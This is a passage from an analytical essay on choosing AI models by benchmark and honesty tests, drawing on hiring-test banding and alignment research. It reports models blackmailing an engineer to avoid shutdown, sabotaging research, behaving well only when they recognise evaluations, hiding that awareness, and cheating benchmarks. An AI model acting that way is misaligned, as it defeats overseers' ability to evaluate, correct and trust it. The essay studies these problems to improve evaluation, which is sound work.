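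Aguinis and colleagues object instead that the formula ignores how well the test predicts job performance. If the test is a poor predictor, applicants with almost equal scores may perform very differently. They therefore set a band of job performance first, then find the test scores that correspond to it. In one example, interview scores on a five-point scale predicted performance well enough that everyone scoring 4.19 or more fell in the top band. Critics objected that this requires an employer to choose a measure of performance first. Aguinis, Cortina and Goldberg (2000) reply in *A Clarifying Note on Differences* that an imperfect measure is better than none. However, their band gets wider when supervisors' ratings are noisier, so an employer who measures performance carelessly would treat more applicants as equal.

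The debate over score banding was never settled. *The controversy over score banding in personnel selection* (Campion, Outtz and colleagues, 2001) presents the views of supporters, critics and neutral observers. A course outline of the article, *Personnel Selection, Placement, and Classification*, reports that Kevin Murphy, one of the neutral observers, thought it would probably be better to make diversity a selection criterion than to bring it in through bands. The same argument applies to honesty. If a company can measure honesty well enough to choose within a band, it can include honesty in the total score and still use the differences in coding scores that banding ignores. Banding is more useful when the second quality is hard to express as a number, such as an expert's impression that a model feels slightly off.

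### What developers check before release

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch, which amounts to a minimum standard. It said it would formally approve each new model's behaviour, considering experts' impressions as well as test results, and would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. Interested users would be able to give direct feedback on some models before launch, in an optional "alpha" phase. OpenAI also promised to publish known limitations even with small updates.

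An alpha phase won't necessarily catch flattery, because volunteers may enjoy it as much as the users in the earlier trial did. It would be more likely to if OpenAI asked volunteers about specific behaviour, such as whether the model had agreed with something they knew to be false. Giving more weight to the expert testers' doubts is a more direct remedy.

According to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Claude 4 was the first model family on which Anthropic ran a live alignment assessment during training. The assessment found that the models were more vulnerable to jailbreaks and to harmful instructions from the companies deploying them. In fictional dilemmas, they sometimes took seriously unethical actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Testing during training gives the developer time to fix a problem, rather than only choose the candidate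 that has the least of it.

Outside bodies also test models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes testing methods developed by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Outside testing matters partly because the public can't easily check whether a developer keeps a promise to block bad launches. A model that fails internal tests is never released, but neither is one dropped for some other reason, and the public can't easily tell which happened.

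### When the honesty test becomes the target

Each of these rules makes the honesty test part of the selection, so the honesty score can now mislead in all the ways the coding score can. The mildest problem is that a model can score well by luck. With 20 questions per model, the highest scorer of five on the honesty test would score about 16 points above average when its true honesty is only 8 points above.

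Training against the test is worse. Kutasov and colleagues did this deliberately, using tests that put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the assistant behaved well.

Training on about 10,000 such responses reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training material it fell to about 1%. But training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

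A buyer who relied on the original test would have seen a blackmail rate close to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had been trained on similar scenarios. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't been trained on such scenarios.

The same experiments also show that good test results can be genuine. In another version, the researchers trained the model on conversations where the assistant gave thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma. This training matched the best result from the test-like scenarios with about one twenty-eighth of the material, and the model also did better on an older version of the audits. A good score on an alignment test is therefore stronger evidence when the developer's training looked nothing like the test.

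Using an honesty test to choose among finished models optimizes for the test less strongly than training on it does. But a developer who keeps adjusting a model's training until it passes the test is training it to pass, even if the training data contains no test questions.

The usual safeguard is to hold out some audits. The developer, or preferably an outside body, keeps a set of tests that nobody uses to train models or choose between candidates. The Claude experiments support this, because separate audits exposed the problem. But an audit is no longer held out once its results affect decisions. If a developer tries ten training methods and releases the model that does best on the audit, the audit has become another selection test, and the winner's result will overstate how good the model is. A developer can limit this problem by running the audit once, on the final candidate, and replacing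 it with new questions if the candidate fails.

Keeping the questions secret doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, compared with 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so reading what the model writes would miss most cases. The 80% figure would be less worrying if the model also mistook most ordinary work for a test, because it would then have little basis for behaving differently when tested.

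A few models that behave well only in tests could undo most of the benefit of a shortlist. Suppose a fifth of the candidates recognise the honesty test and score 95 on it, however honest they are in ordinary work. A shortlist of five would include at least one of them 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), and one of them would then almost always be selected. If these models have average honesty in ordinary work, the expected gain falls from 11.6 points to about 4.

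Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for developers, warns that a deceptive model that can recognise evaluations might appear harmless during them and behave differently after release. It argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internal workings so they can look for unstated awareness of being tested and alter a model's internal state during a test. Apollo has an interest in getting that access, but the argument is sound. A held-out audit protects against developers training on its questions, but a model that recognises tests in general calls for other methods, such as checking its behaviour in real work.

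### Following the rejected checkpoints

Checking selection rules against real work would require a validation study like those psychologists run for hiring tests. Few benchmark makers do anything close to this. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 31.2% of the papers compared results with a more realistic setting, while 35.2% compared their benchmark with other benchmarks. The review covers papers up to 2024, so practice may have improved since.

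In a more recent study, Zhu tested whether scores on four economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, could be predicted from the other scores on the same leaderboard. A simple average of the other scores accounted for 77% of the variation in the hidden benchmark, and a more detailed summary based on three factors accounted for 81%. Zhu acknowledges that both of the study's tests use only leaderboard scores, so they don't show whether high scorers do better in real professional work.

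*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) has the same limitation. Kearns built a model that separates a language model's capability from its size and from measurement error, and it predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than earlier methods did. But as Kearns points out, users care whether a system can do mathematics, for instance to file their taxes, not how it scores on any particular mathematics benchmark.

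In a better study, the developer would save all twenty checkpoints, record their benchmark scores and write down its selection rule before choosing one. With customers' permission, an outside team would then draw a thousand jobs from their ordinary work and give the same jobs to every checkpoint. To keep customers safe, the rejected checkpoints would work on copies, and nobody would use their output. Engineers who didn't know which checkpoint had done a job would judge whether the work was acceptable and whether the model had reported its failures honestly. They would record refusals and unreadable answers separately.

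With results for the rejected checkpoints as well, the researchers could test separately whether selection had lowered honesty and whether honesty and score were negatively correlated in the pool. They could also read how the highest scorers had passed the benchmark to check whether those checkpoints had cheated.

One developer's pool wouldn't be enough. If the true correlation is −0.2, choosing the best of twenty lowers honesty by 0.37 standard deviations on average, while the honesty of individual winners varies by nearly one standard deviation. Researchers who compared only the winners with their pools' averages would need about 50 separate choices for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If they used the correlation across all the checkpoints, about ten pools of twenty would be enough, provided the checkpoints varied independently. Checkpoints from a single run are closely related, so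 the real number would be higher, and the pools should ideally come from several developers.

The study could also compare selection rules with almost no extra work. Once the researchers know how every checkpoint behaved at work, they can apply each rule to the original test scores and see which checkpoint it would have chosen. If, over many pools, the checkpoint that tested as most honest among the top five was no more honest at work than the top scorer, the company would know that its honesty test didn't justify giving up coding ability.
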